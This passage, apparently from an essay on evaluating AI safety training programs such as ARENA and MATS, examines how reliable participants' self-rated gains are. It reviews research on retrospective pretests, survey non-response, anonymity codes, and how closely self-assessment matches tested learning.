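The gap alone doesn't show which pretest was wrong. Parents may have overstated their good behavior on the first day, when they were answering strangers' questions, and been more candid at the end. Or, once the program was over, they may have exaggerated their early failings to make their progress look greater. Their standards could also have risen most for the behavior the program taught.

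Hill and Betz also found that the ordinary pretest gave effect sizes comparable to those published from research trials of the same program. This agreement favors the ordinary pretest, but it is weaker evidence if the trials relied on the same kind of self-rating. Hill and Betz recommend the ordinary pretest for measuring a program's effects and the retrospective pretest for learning how participants experienced the change.

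Pratt and colleagues preferred the retrospective pretest for their home-visiting program, also based on parents' answers. They worried about mothers who didn't yet know what good care involved, whereas Hill and Betz worried about parents who knew which answer was expected. AI safety surveys contain questions that raise each concern, since a newcomer may not know what a good evaluation looks like, but everyone on an AI safety course knows they are supposed to care about AI safety.

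ARENA asks participants how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them, and the 8.0 cohort's average rose from 7.4 to 8.7. One of ARENA's main selection criteria is how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. People chosen for their commitment have a reason to sound committed on the first survey and at least as committed on the last. The true increase could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.3 points.

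### Looking good in order to get in

People may also distort a pretest to gain access to the training. Aiken and West, in *Invalidity of True Experiments*, list this among the biases that affect self-ratings before a program and diminish after it. The direction of the distortion depends on what applicants think will get them in. They may understate their skill when applying for remedial help and overstate it when applying to a selective course. If an applicant's skill rises 2 points, from 4 to 6, and they answer honestly at the end, the measured gain is 3 points if they first rated themselves 3 and 1 point if they first rated themselves 5.

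Aiken and West warn that applicants who overstate their abilities to get a place can bias even a randomized experiment. Suppose two groups of applicants have a true level of 4, but both claim to be at 5. One group takes the course, reaches 6 and reports it accurately. The other learns nothing and claims 5 again because its members still hope to join the next cohort. The experiment shows an effect of 1 point when the true effect is 2. Training programs may naturally draw their comparison group from a waiting list, but the people on it still have a motive to impress.

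The timing of ARENA's first survey reduces this risk. ARENA sent the 8.0 cohort its final decisions on April 15, and participants filled in the survey before the course began on May 25. If they did so after accepting their places, a high rating could no longer help them get in.

Participants might still have felt assessed. ARENA lists their average first ratings under "Participant Quality Indicators," alongside its coding test and interviews, as evidence that it selected good people. It also says the same ratings show room for improvement. A program can present almost any baseline favorably, because a high one makes the intake look stronger and a low one leaves more room for a large gain.

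A program that takes its baseline from the application form has a more serious problem, because applicants have a reason to present themselves well. They are in the same position as the job applicant in Newsom's (2025) example of social desirability, who is asked "are you a hard worker?" The program could collect the baseline again after making offers and tell participants that their answers will not affect their place.

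### What everyone stands to gain

ARENA's own staff surveyed the 8.0 cohort, then wrote and published the impact report, in which they thank Coefficient Giving for its support. Even honest organizers in this position can make choices that favor large gains. In a review of research on retrospective pretests, Kelly notes that these pretests tempt service providers because a lower baseline makes a program's effect look stronger.

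Participants have reasons to keep organizers happy. AI safety is a small field, and the people who run or teach a program may later write a participant's reference or know whoever is hiring. Some MATS alumni count a mentor's reference among the program's benefits. Two ARENA 8.0 participants were in hiring processes that resulted directly from their attendance, and a speaker from MATS, where some of the audience might apply next, gave one of the careers talks.

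Alumni can have similar reasons to say what organizers want to hear. In a survey that MATS ran in 2024, 39 percent of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations. This could mean references or suggestions of where to apply, and MATS might provide either.

These incentives make bias plausible, but they don't show how much there is. Participants do feel free to criticize some things. About ten of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 complained about the morning lectures, and one MATS alum called the experience "slightly negative" overall. But candid comments don't guarantee candid self-ratings, because rating yourself a 4 after five weeks of teaching reflects on you as well as the teacher, while a complaint about rushed lectures reflects only on the teacher.

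### The people who don't answer

The 2024 MATS survey had 72 responses, or 46 percent of the alumni of the first four MATS programs. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't answer. Of those who answered, 78 percent were working on AI alignment or control, in a job or internship or as independent researchers. The table shows what the figure for all 157 would be under different assumptions about the other 85.

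| Share of non-respondents doing this work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39% (half the rate among respondents) | 57% |
| 78% (the same rate) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The top and bottom rows show the limits of what is possible, and neither is likely. The second row is more realistic because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. Its assumption lowers the figure by 21 percentage points.

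The same reasoning applies to average ratings. With a 46 percent response rate, each point of difference between respondents' and non-respondents' average ratings puts the true average 0.54 points away from the reported one. If respondents rated a program's value at 8 out of 10 and non-respondents would have rated it at 6, the average for everyone would be 6.9.

Late replies to the MATS alumni survey hint at who was missing from the original data. MATS found one respondent (1.4 percent) working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful and which many people in AI safety disapprove of. Two more alumni doing such work first completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. MATS reasonably objects to adding only these two to the total, because other alumni also replied late. Still, two of the three people who gave this unwelcome answer were not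 in the original data.

Almost no participants are missing from ARENA's final surveys. Of the 27 people who started ARENA 8.0, one left and the other 26 answered. Their average self-reported gain in building a DQN agent was 4.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The person who left could have reported a gain or loss of at most 9 points, so the average for all 27 must be between 4.1 and 4.8.

Nearly everyone answers a survey on the last day, but they are still among the organizers and may need a reference within weeks. Two years later, alumni may be freer to say that they learned little, but fewer of them reply. A program can avoid this problem for jobs and publications by looking them up, but it can only learn how participants rate their own skills by asking them. MATS said that it was researching where each alum had ended up, since this information is usually public.

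Payment can raise the response rate. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, mailed a questionnaire to 324 American veterans and randomly varied the payment. The response rate was 68.1 percent with $20 and 52.8 percent with $10. Paying all 157 MATS alumni $20 would cost about $3,100, although people with well-paid research jobs might need a larger sum.

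### Would anonymity help?

An anonymous survey makes it harder to pair a participant's first and last answers. A common solution is a self-generated code, which participants build from facts they should remember, such as their birth month and their mother's initial. Researchers have tested these codes mainly with students:

- *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that codes linked 92 percent of cases over a month and 78 percent over a year, with very few wrong links.
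- Grube, Morgan and Kearney, in *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies*, matched 71 percent of Irish students' questionnaires exactly over a month, and 88 percent when they let one of the code's seven elements differ.
- *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information* checked the codes of 745 students against a separate system of anonymous stickers. The codes matched 75.2 percent of pairs correctly and 2.7 percent wrongly, and left the rest unmatched.

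At that last rate, a cohort of 26 would give about 20 usable pairs. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence*, the protocol for a trial of a school theater program, says that codes work better in small groups but that personal details in them can worry young people and their parents. Adults in a cohort of 26 might worry too, because a birth month and an initial could be enough to identify someone.

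If the same people answer both surveys, organizers can calculate the average gain without codes by subtracting the first survey's average from the second's. They need codes to calculate how much individual gains vary.

Successful matching doesn't show that anonymous answers are more honest. *Design and Application of Self-Generated Identification Codes* (2017) describes a group in engineering education that adopted codes hoping more students would trust it with their data. Murdoch and colleagues tested the effect of privacy directly by randomly assigning the veterans to one of three levels of privacy and asking about sensitive experiences. Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6 to 33.3 percent, with the highest rate at the middle level rather than the fully anonymous one. They suggest that privacy may affect who replies more than how honestly people answer. Skill ratings are far less sensitive,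 so the result may not apply to a training program.

An outside collector could keep names, match each participant's answers, and give organizers only the averages. Students tend to rate university teachers higher when they sign the form or when the teacher stays in the room, which gives this approach some indirect support. But those students are rating their teachers rather than themselves, and a participant who wants to help a program impress its funder can inflate a self-rating no matter who collects it.

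Programs can also promise that nobody who writes references or selects people for jobs will see individual answers. This suggestion is based on reasoning rather than a trial. Participants can more easily believe the promise if someone outside the program holds the data.

None of these measures would correct the ratings of people who sincerely overrate themselves. Newsom distinguishes impression management, an attempt to look good to others, from self-deception, an unrealistically positive view of oneself. Privacy can reduce impression management but not self-deception.

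A program could measure how privacy affects its ratings by randomly assigning half of each cohort to answer anonymously to an outsider and the other half to answer to the organizers as usual. With 13 people in each half and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their average final ratings would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, too large to detect a one-point bias. Combining four cohorts would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points, which would be small enough.

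## How closely do self-rated gains match tested gains?

Researchers can check a self-rating by giving the same person a test. Whether the two agree depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

- Did the group learn anything?
- How much did the group learn on average?
- Who learned most?

A survey can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose that, before and after a course, four participants say how many of ten described tasks they can complete and also attempt the tasks. The table compares their tested gains with the self-reported gains that three imaginary surveys might produce.

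| Participant | Tested gain | Survey A | Survey B | Survey C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

All three surveys correctly show that the group learned something. Survey A also ranks the participants correctly, but its average self-rated gain is 2 tasks too high. Survey B's average is exactly right, but its ratings have zero correlation with the tested gains. Survey C has both faults.

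A funder comparing the cost of two programs needs self-ratings to give the right average gain, while an organizer who wants to know which participants need extra help needs them to rank participants correctly. Knowing only that a group learned something is rarely useful, since almost anyone would learn something from five weeks of full-time study.

### A course in resuscitating children

*The Retrospective Pre-Post* (Bhanji, Gottesman and colleagues, 2012) compared both kinds of self-reported gain with test results. The participants were 47 third-year medical students at McGill University who took a four-hour course in pediatric resuscitation. All but one already had a certificate in adult resuscitation, and the same doctor taught every group.

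Before and after the course, the students rated their understanding of the subject from 1 to 5 and then answered 22 multiple-choice questions taken from the exams that certify people in pediatric resuscitation. At the end, they also gave a retrospective pretest. The researchers made two versions of the multiple-choice test and tried both on 18 other people, whose median score was the same on each.

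The average self-rating rose from 1.9 to 3.7 with either baseline, and the median test score rose from 13 to 18, so both surveys correctly showed that the group had learned something. But the correlation between self-rated and tested gains was −0.02 with the ordinary pretest and −0.13 with the retrospective one. The students who reported the largest gains were generally not the ones whose scores rose most. Bhanji and colleagues concluded that students could tell that they had learned but not how much.

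Even the first half of that conclusion needs caution. With the ordinary pretest, 46 of the 47 students reported a gain, and with the retrospective pretest all 47 did. If nearly everyone reports a gain whether or not a course works, the survey will be right about effective courses but unable to distinguish them from ineffective ones.

The researchers could partly check this because they also asked about two subjects the course did not cover, pediatric fractures and toxicology. Of the 94 possible changes in rating (47 students rating two subjects each), 29 occurred with the ordinary pretest and 11 with the retrospective one.

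Bhanji and colleagues count this in favor of the retrospective pretest. But the students gave their retrospective and final ratings in one sitting, so anyone who noticed that the course had skipped fractures only had to write the same number twice. To show no change from the ordinary pretest, they had to repeat the number they chose several hours earlier. The counts also include ratings that fell, so they don't show that either method exaggerates learning.

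It is even harder to tell whether the students' ratings rose by the right amount. Their average rating rose by 1.8 points on a scale spanning 4 points, or 45 percent of the range. The 5-point rise in test scores was only 15 percent of the range, which ran from −11 to 22 because the test deducted half a point for each wrong answer. A student who answered every question would go from 13 to 18 by getting about 19 right instead of 16.

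That makes the ratings look inflated, but the test gain was large compared with the differences between students. The middle half of the scores spanned 4 points each time, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 and an effect size of about 1.7. So whether the self-ratings look too generous depends on how the evaluator converts the two measures to the same units. A test that had students do the tasks they had rated themselves on would avoid much of this problem.

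### Why the correlations could be too low

The students may have had some idea of how much they had learned, despite the near-zero correlations. At any one point, their ratings of resuscitation took at most three different values, so many students must have reported identical gains, and the survey couldn't rank those students against each other.

A coarse scale weakens the correlation between self-rated and tested gains, but it would not completely hide a strong one. For a rough calculation, suppose that students' beliefs about their gains correlate at 0.40 with their tested gains, but the survey records only whether each student thinks their gain was large or small. The correlation drops to about 0.32 if half the students report a large gain, and to about 0.23 if only a tenth do.

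The students may also have learned similar amounts. They were in the same year, nearly all had passed the same adult course, and they had the same teacher for the same four hours. When real differences are small, a few lucky guesses on the test can determine who seems to have learned most. Each gain also contains the random errors of two measurements, which is why Howard's team distrusted correlations between gains.

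With only 47 students, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3. The results are consistent with a weak relationship, such as the one among the taught students in Texas, but hard to reconcile with a strong one.

Most AI safety cohorts would face the same difficulty. ARENA's scale has ten points instead of five, but many ARENA 8.0 participants gave themselves 10 for building a transformer, and the scale can't separate them. A low correlation in a cohort like this would be weak evidence that participants judge themselves badly, but it would still mean that organizers couldn't use the ratings to tell who had learned most.

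### What larger reviews have found

Sitzmann and colleagues combined 166 studies of 41,237 learners, three-quarters of them university students and most of the rest employees. Self-assessed knowledge correlated at about 0.34 with the knowledge that learners demonstrated and at about 0.59 with motivation.

A correlation of 0.34 is more useful than a coin toss, but not by much. If an evaluator picked two learners at random, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 61 percent of the time. The one with the higher self-rating would be the more motivated of the two about 70 percent of the time. (Both figures assume that ratings and scores follow bell curves.)

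These results show how well self-ratings identify who knows more, but not whether the average rating is too high. They come from many subjects and kinds of survey, so self-ratings in a particular course could be much more or less accurate.

Self-assessments matched learning more closely when people practiced assessing themselves and received feedback on their accuracy and their performance. Even then, Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-assessments were more strongly related to motivation than to learning. A program could provide this practice by asking participants to predict their score on each week's exercises and then showing them the result, so they could notice whether they were rating themselves too high or too low. But their standards would probably change during the program, so their final ratings might become more accurate but less comparable with their first-day ratings.

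The match was also closer when people rated their current knowledge than when they rated how much they had gained. This is unsurprising, since judging a gain means judging two levels of knowledge, one of them from memory. It suggests that a program should ask "how well can you do this now?" rather than "how much did you learn?", although it would also need a baseline to measure learning.

How a rating will be used can also affect its accuracy. Andrade's *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 122 trainee teachers graded themselves for a course. Half of them knew that their self-grade would count for 5 percent of their final grade. Both groups tended to grade themselves more generously than their professors did. Self-grades were still closely related to professors' grades in the group whose self-grades didn't count, but there was no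 such relationship in the other group. A survey that seems accurate when a program uses it to help participants study could become much less accurate if the program used it to decide whom to recommend for jobs.

Self-ratings match test scores more closely in studies of language learning. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, published in 2021, combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.466. At that level, if two people were chosen at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher test score about 65 percent of the time.

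Language learners have some advantages over people on a technical course in judging their own skill. Someone who orders a meal in French finds out at once whether the waiter understood. Learners can also easily picture what a question about holding a conversation or reading a newspaper means. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores depended significantly on the criteria learners used to judge themselves, whether they had training in self-assessment, and how many items the questionnaire had. The number of points on the rating scale made no significant difference, so switching from a 5-point to a 10-point scale may not help much unless people's answers are concentrated on a few points.

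Language studies can also include both beginners and fluent speakers, who are easy to tell apart. Participants in a selective program have a narrower range of skill. If their skill varied half as much as in the language studies, a correlation of 0.466 would fall to about 0.25, even if people judged themselves just as well.

*Measuring self-assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002) cites a 1989 review of 44 studies in higher education. Correlations between self-assessments and outside measures ranged from −0.05 to 0.82, with an average of 0.39. Given that range, an AI safety program can't judge how accurate its own participants are from the average alone.

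### Recent studies of AI literacy and programming

AI literacy, the ability to understand and use AI, is closer to the content of AI safety courses than most subjects in these reviews, but it is much broader and less technical than what ARENA teaches. The recent studies also measured what people knew at one time, not what they gained from a course.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The combined correlation was 0.055 (95 percent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). At that correlation, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher test score about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

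A narrow range of ability is unlikely to explain the weak match between self-ratings and test scores, because the largest study tested 2,131 German-speaking adults. A poor test is also an unlikely explanation. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced one of the tests, the 51-question AICOS. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with another AI knowledge test but only 0.04 with self-ratings. Mostly random scores would not have correlated that well with the other test.

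The pooled figure is less reliable than one would expect from the number of participants. All three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the problem might lie with that questionnaire. Verí also notes that the largest study's correlation doesn't match its reported significance level, and cautions against relying on the weight that study receives.

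*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside that research program, found slightly higher correlations. In it, 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers rated their AI literacy and answered multiple-choice questions covering the same broad areas. The correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between teachers' ratings of how well they understood AI concepts and their scores on questions about those concepts.

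The wording of the questions may explain part of the mismatch. Teachers rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." One test question asked which of four tasks suited a high "temperature," a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A teacher who uses a chatbot every day could honestly agree with the statement without having heard of the setting. Their self-rating would be fair, but for a different skill from the one tested.

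Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups by profile, and described the 43 teachers in one group as overestimating their competence and the 59 in another as underestimating it. Errors in both directions can leave a cohort's average about right while making individual ratings misleading, as in Survey B above. But the groups are based on how each teacher compares with the others, so they can't show whether the teachers as a whole were too confident.

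Prior training did not guarantee more accurate self-ratings. Among the 186 teachers who had already studied AI literacy, 75 belonged to a group whose members generally rated themselves slightly above average but scored around or below average on the test. There was no comparable group among the 102 teachers without such training. The trained and untrained teachers may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that the training made anyone overconfident.

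Experiments give better evidence that training can lead people to overstate what they know. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students from a control class. The researchers also randomly assigned people to a short introduction to GPS or to another subject. The GPS group claimed to know more about made-up GPS terms and was more confident about real material that the training hadn't covered.

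An introductory course can teach people something while also leading them to overestimate how much they learned. A course that raises people's standards can have the opposite effect, leading them to underestimate their gains. Both could happen in the same cohort of newcomers to interpretability. Some may learn how little they know, while others may learn enough vocabulary for unfamiliar ideas to sound familiar. Self-ratings would then be a poor guide to who had learned most, even if the average looked reasonable.

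*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 60 people took a 16-question Python test and estimated how many questions they had got right. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with their scores, although programming should be easier to judge because a program either runs or fails. The correlation with scores was 0.28 for years of Python experience and 0.06 for years of programming in any language. A sample of 60 is too small to distinguish 0.35 from 0.28, so people's estimates of their own results may have predicted their scores little better than their years of Python experience did.

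That question was unusually precise. Participants did not have to decide what an expert was or remember how good they had been five weeks earlier. If people are only moderately accurate about a test they have just taken, there is little reason to expect answers to ARENA's broad question about reinforcement learning to rank participants accurately. Answers to its more specific question about building a DQN agent may rank them more accurately.

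A single overall correlation also gives an organizer little help in improving a course, because it doesn't show which tasks participants misjudge. For this reason, *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) recommends comparing students' claims with their performance task by task. Participants might, for example, be right about whether they can train an agent but wrong about whether they can explain why it failed.

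### Comparing two ways of teaching

Organizers often want to know which of two teaching methods works better. Self-ratings can favor the less effective one, as a well-known experiment shows. Errors in self-ratings cancel out only if participants taught by each method overrate their gains by the same amount.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest), then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium, then an active class on fluids.

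Both formats used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried to solve each problem in small groups before the instructor gave the same solution. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the tests.

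Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Anyone who chose between the formats by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the less effective one. Students favored lectures in both subjects, and the result did not depend on which instructor taught which format.

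Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook a smooth explanation for learning. Students who rated the instructor as effective felt that they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for these ratings, the class format no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Struggling with a problem showed students what they didn't understand, whereas watching an expert solve it made it look easy.

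Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately, in that their feeling of learning was more positively related to their test scores. Newcomers may have little to judge by except how clear the class seemed, which is a concern for programs that recruit people from other fields.

The experiment is limited as evidence about self-reported gains because students answered a direct question about each class and did not rate their skill before and after it. They also judged single 90-minute classes, and people on a five-week course have more time to discover that the difficult exercises helped. In a semester-long active physics course that began with a 20-minute talk about the method and the evidence for it, more than 65 percent of students told Deslauriers and colleagues afterward that their view of the method's effectiveness had improved. But that course had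 no comparison group that missed the talk.

The difference does not always disappear with time. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared students' opinions of whole courses. In courses with little group activity, 77 percent felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in courses with a lot of it. The comparison was not randomized, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

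Students do not always prefer lectures. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, who had sessions on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms. Students in the active sessions scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test than those in the passive sessions, and rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations higher.

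The active sessions may have felt easier than those at Harvard. Students discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they were already used to learning in teams. The bias seems to depend on how a class feels, which can differ between two versions of the same method, so an organizer can't correct for it by assuming that participants always underrate active teaching.

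In the medical school survey, students correctly reported learning more from the active sessions, but their ratings were much less accurate about how much the sessions helped different students. Boedeker and colleagues divided the students by their grades from the previous year. In the upper half, the active sessions raised test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but raised the feeling of learning by 0.48. In the lower half, they raised test scores by about 0.48 and the feeling of learning by about 0.64.

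AI safety programs make many comparisons of this kind. If ARENA replaced some of its harder coding exercises with clear, well-prepared talks, participants might finish the week more confident but less able to do the work. Self-ratings could similarly mislead a funder comparing a demanding bootcamp with a program of lectures and discussions. A short test at the end of each version would at least show whether participants learned more from the one they preferred.

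## How can a survey reveal its own bias?

A program that can't test its participants can still check whether they report gains where none should exist. Suppose an AI safety course teaches reinforcement learning but not database design, and its surveys ask about both. If ratings rise by 3 points for reinforcement learning and stay level for database design, participants aren't simply marking everything higher on the last day. If ratings for database design rise by 2 points, something other than teaching is raising them, and it has probably raised the reinforcement learning ratings too.

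The question about database design is an untaught control item, which evaluators in other fields call a nonequivalent dependent variable. In *Using nonequivalent dependent variables to reduce internal validity threats in quasi‐experiments*, Coryn and Hobson (2011) argue for using such measures more often in studies that can't assign people to groups at random. In training research, Haccoun and Hamtiaux (1994) proposed the method for knowledge tests given to a single trained group and named it the internal referencing strategy. The evaluator compares the gain on content the course covered with the gain on content it left out, so the participants serve as their own comparison group.

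Frese, Beimel and Schoenborn (2003), in *Action training for charismatic leadership*, used the strategy to evaluate a day and a half of training in how to communicate a vision to staff. In two studies, with 25 and 22 people, participants improved at the behaviors the training covered but not at public speaking, which it didn't cover. Frese and colleagues consider this design better in many ways than comparison with an untrained group that wasn't chosen at random. Practice with the test and the attention of being studied should affect taught and untaught behaviors alike. To give a separate untrained group the same attention, an evaluator would have to run a sham course. With so few participants, though, the studies could have missed a small gain in public speaking.

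### When the comparison works

With self-ratings, the two gains consist of:

- taught gain = learning + bias on taught items
- untaught gain = spillover + bias on untaught items

Spillover is real improvement on untaught content that the course causes indirectly. Subtracting one gain from the other gives:

difference = learning − spillover + (bias on taught items − bias on untaught items)

The difference between reported gains on taught and untaught items is a fair estimate of learning if the training doesn't affect knowledge of the untaught content and the bias is the same on both kinds of item. In the table, participants always learn 2 points' worth of the taught content.

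| Situation | Spillover | Bias, taught | Bias, untaught | Taught gain | Untaught gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover, equal bias | 0 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning spills over | 1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Participants inflate only taught items | 0 | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Standards rise only for taught items | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Spillover is likely on technical courses. Someone who writes Python for five weeks may get better at building databases even if the course doesn't cover them, and subtracting that gain would remove learning that the course produced.

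Unequal bias is a bigger problem, because people expect a course to improve what it claims to teach. With the self-help tapes described earlier, an evaluator who used self-esteem as the untaught control for tapes labeled "memory" would still find more reported improvement in memory, and would wrongly credit the tapes with it. An untaught item can reveal a good mood on the last day or a general wish to show progress, but not a belief that the course must have improved the specific skill it claimed to teach.

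Participants may also recognize the control item, as the medical students on the resuscitation course could have done when asked about fractures. A control works better if it sounds like something the course might have taught.

The taught and untaught items should also be about equally difficult. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?*, an online learning experiment, compared performance on practiced and unpracticed questions, but every participant practiced the same ones. People did worse on the unpracticed questions even when they had only read the text, which suggests that those questions were already harder. A program with optional topics could avoid this problem by teaching one topic to its spring cohort and another to its autumn cohort, and asking both cohorts about both topics.

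### Four survey formats for 139 managers

Taylor, Russ-Eft and Taylor applied the same logic to the retrospective pretest in 2009, as Nimon and colleagues describe. They measured the improvement people reported in something the program didn't cover, since any reported improvement there would suggest that the method inflates gains. They also noted that this could happen when people rate their present and past skill together and give the past a lower number by rule of thumb, without thinking about what they could do at the time.

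Nimon and colleagues then tested whether the survey's layout affects this inflation. Their four-day course taught 163 managers in 15 classes to adapt their leadership to each employee's needs, and 139 returned usable surveys. The researchers went down the class lists and assigned managers in rotation to four survey formats. Two of the four formats included an ordinary pretest. At the end of the course, managers either completed the posttest and retrospective pretest as separate forms, each with its own envelope, or gave both answers side by side on one form.

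Two of the scales measured skills related to the course: making goals clear and encouraging staff to express their opinions. The control scale measured involvement in work, which the course didn't cover, with statements such as "The work is stimulating." The table gives the retrospective gains, first as effect sizes and then in points on the 7-point scale. The "taught" columns average the gains on the two skills.

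| Format | Taught (effect size) | Untaught | Difference | Taught (points) | Untaught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forms, with pretest | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Separate forms, no pretest | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Side by side, with pretest | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Side by side, no pretest | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

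(For the last format, Nimon and colleagues give the average effect size as 1.05, although the two separate figures they report, 0.80 and 1.23, average 1.02.)

Managers reported gains on the untaught scale in every format, and all but the smallest were statistically significant. Effect sizes for both taught and untaught content were larger when the answers were side by side. Nimon and colleagues concluded that this layout encourages people to report an improvement whether or not they made one.

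After subtracting the untaught gain, the effect sizes still average 0.43 for separate forms and 0.72 for side-by-side answers. All the managers took the same course, so the four formats should agree if the untaught gain captured all of the bias. Perhaps the side-by-side layout inflates ratings of taught skills more than other ratings, a bias that subtraction can't remove. The gap of 0.29 could also be due to chance, since a rough calculation puts its margin of error at about 0.3.

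The columns in points suggest another explanation, which is that managers' ratings varied less when they answered side by side, especially for the past, and this made the effect size larger. These managers didn't report much more improvement. After subtracting the untaught gain, the average is 0.34 points for separate forms and 0.33 for side-by-side answers. A funder who saw only the effect sizes would think that one layout had revealed, or invented, far more learning than the other.

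It isn't clear why the managers reported gains on the untaught scale. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether people would report similar gains after just filling in the forms. Some of the increase may be real, because four days of thinking about leadership could make a manager's job seem more interesting. The untaught gain may also understate the bias on the other scales. In the two formats with a pretest, managers initially rated their involvement in work at about 6 out of 7, compared with about 5.6 for the two skills, so they had less room to inflate their later involvement ratings.

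Separate forms did better in another comparison that doesn't depend on effect sizes. About a week before the course, the managers took a test in which they chose the best response to each of 20 leadership situations. The table shows how closely their scores correlated with their ratings of how skilled they had been before the course.

| Rating of earlier skill | Making goals clear | Encouraging opinions |
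|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretest | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Retrospective, separate forms, with pretest | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Retrospective, separate forms, no pretest | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Retrospective, side by side, with pretest | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Retrospective, side by side, no pretest | 0.00 | 0.29 |

This is evidence that people can judge their earlier skill better after a course than before it, at least if they answer on separate forms. Each retrospective correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the ordering of the four formats is uncertain. Managers also learned during the course how effective their usual responses were. They may have adjusted their retrospective ratings to match that feedback, in which case such ratings wouldn't be as accurate after a course without it.

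### Can the retrospective pretest replace the ordinary one?

In 2007, Allen and Nimon wrote that research across many kinds of measures had found retrospective pretests more accurate. The 2011 experiment, which they both worked on, suggested that accuracy depends on the form. In 2020, the *International Journal of Behavioral Development* published a defense of the retrospective design by Little and colleagues and a critical commentary by Laura Hill in the same issue.

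*University students experience the COVID-19 induced shift to remote instruction*, which quotes the definition that Little and colleagues use, shows why the design is practical. Universities had moved teaching online so suddenly that a randomized trial was impractical. The study also argues that students' standards for judging online teaching might change once they had experienced it. A retrospective pretest can help with that problem and replace a baseline that nobody collected, but not the comparison group that a randomized trial would have provided.

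In *Back to the future*, Hill disputes the claims that retrospective pretests are less biased than ordinary ones, estimate effects more accurately and are necessarily better. She writes that replacing ordinary pretests with them "often introduces new problems." She also criticizes evaluators for overlooking influences that affect every rating, including the posttest.

The main disagreement is over whether a larger retrospective gain is more accurate. Nimon and colleagues agree with Hill that evaluators can't assume it is, even though they found evidence for retrospective ratings themselves.

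Their results also suggest that the question is too broad. Little and colleagues define the design as one in which participants rate each item twice in a single sitting. The managers with separate envelopes and those who gave both ratings side by side all did this, but only the separate forms gave retrospective ratings that consistently agreed with the earlier test. Evaluators therefore need to assess the particular form they plan to use. In *Revisiting the utility of retrospective pre-post designs*, Geldhof, Warner and colleagues recommend a pilot that includes both ratings and qualitative evidence, and they illustrate the process with a survey for parenting programs.

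Interviews can uncover problems that don't show up in averages. Young and Kallemeyn (2019), in *Testing the Retrospective Pretest with High School Youth in Out-of-School Time Programs*, collected all three ratings from 4,311 teenagers in After School Matters. On a 5-point scale, the ordinary pretest averaged 4.06 and the retrospective one 4.01, which suggests almost no response shift. But 19 of the 30 teenagers they interviewed showed signs of one. For example, several had first taken "problem solving" to mean math problems and understood it more broadly by the end.

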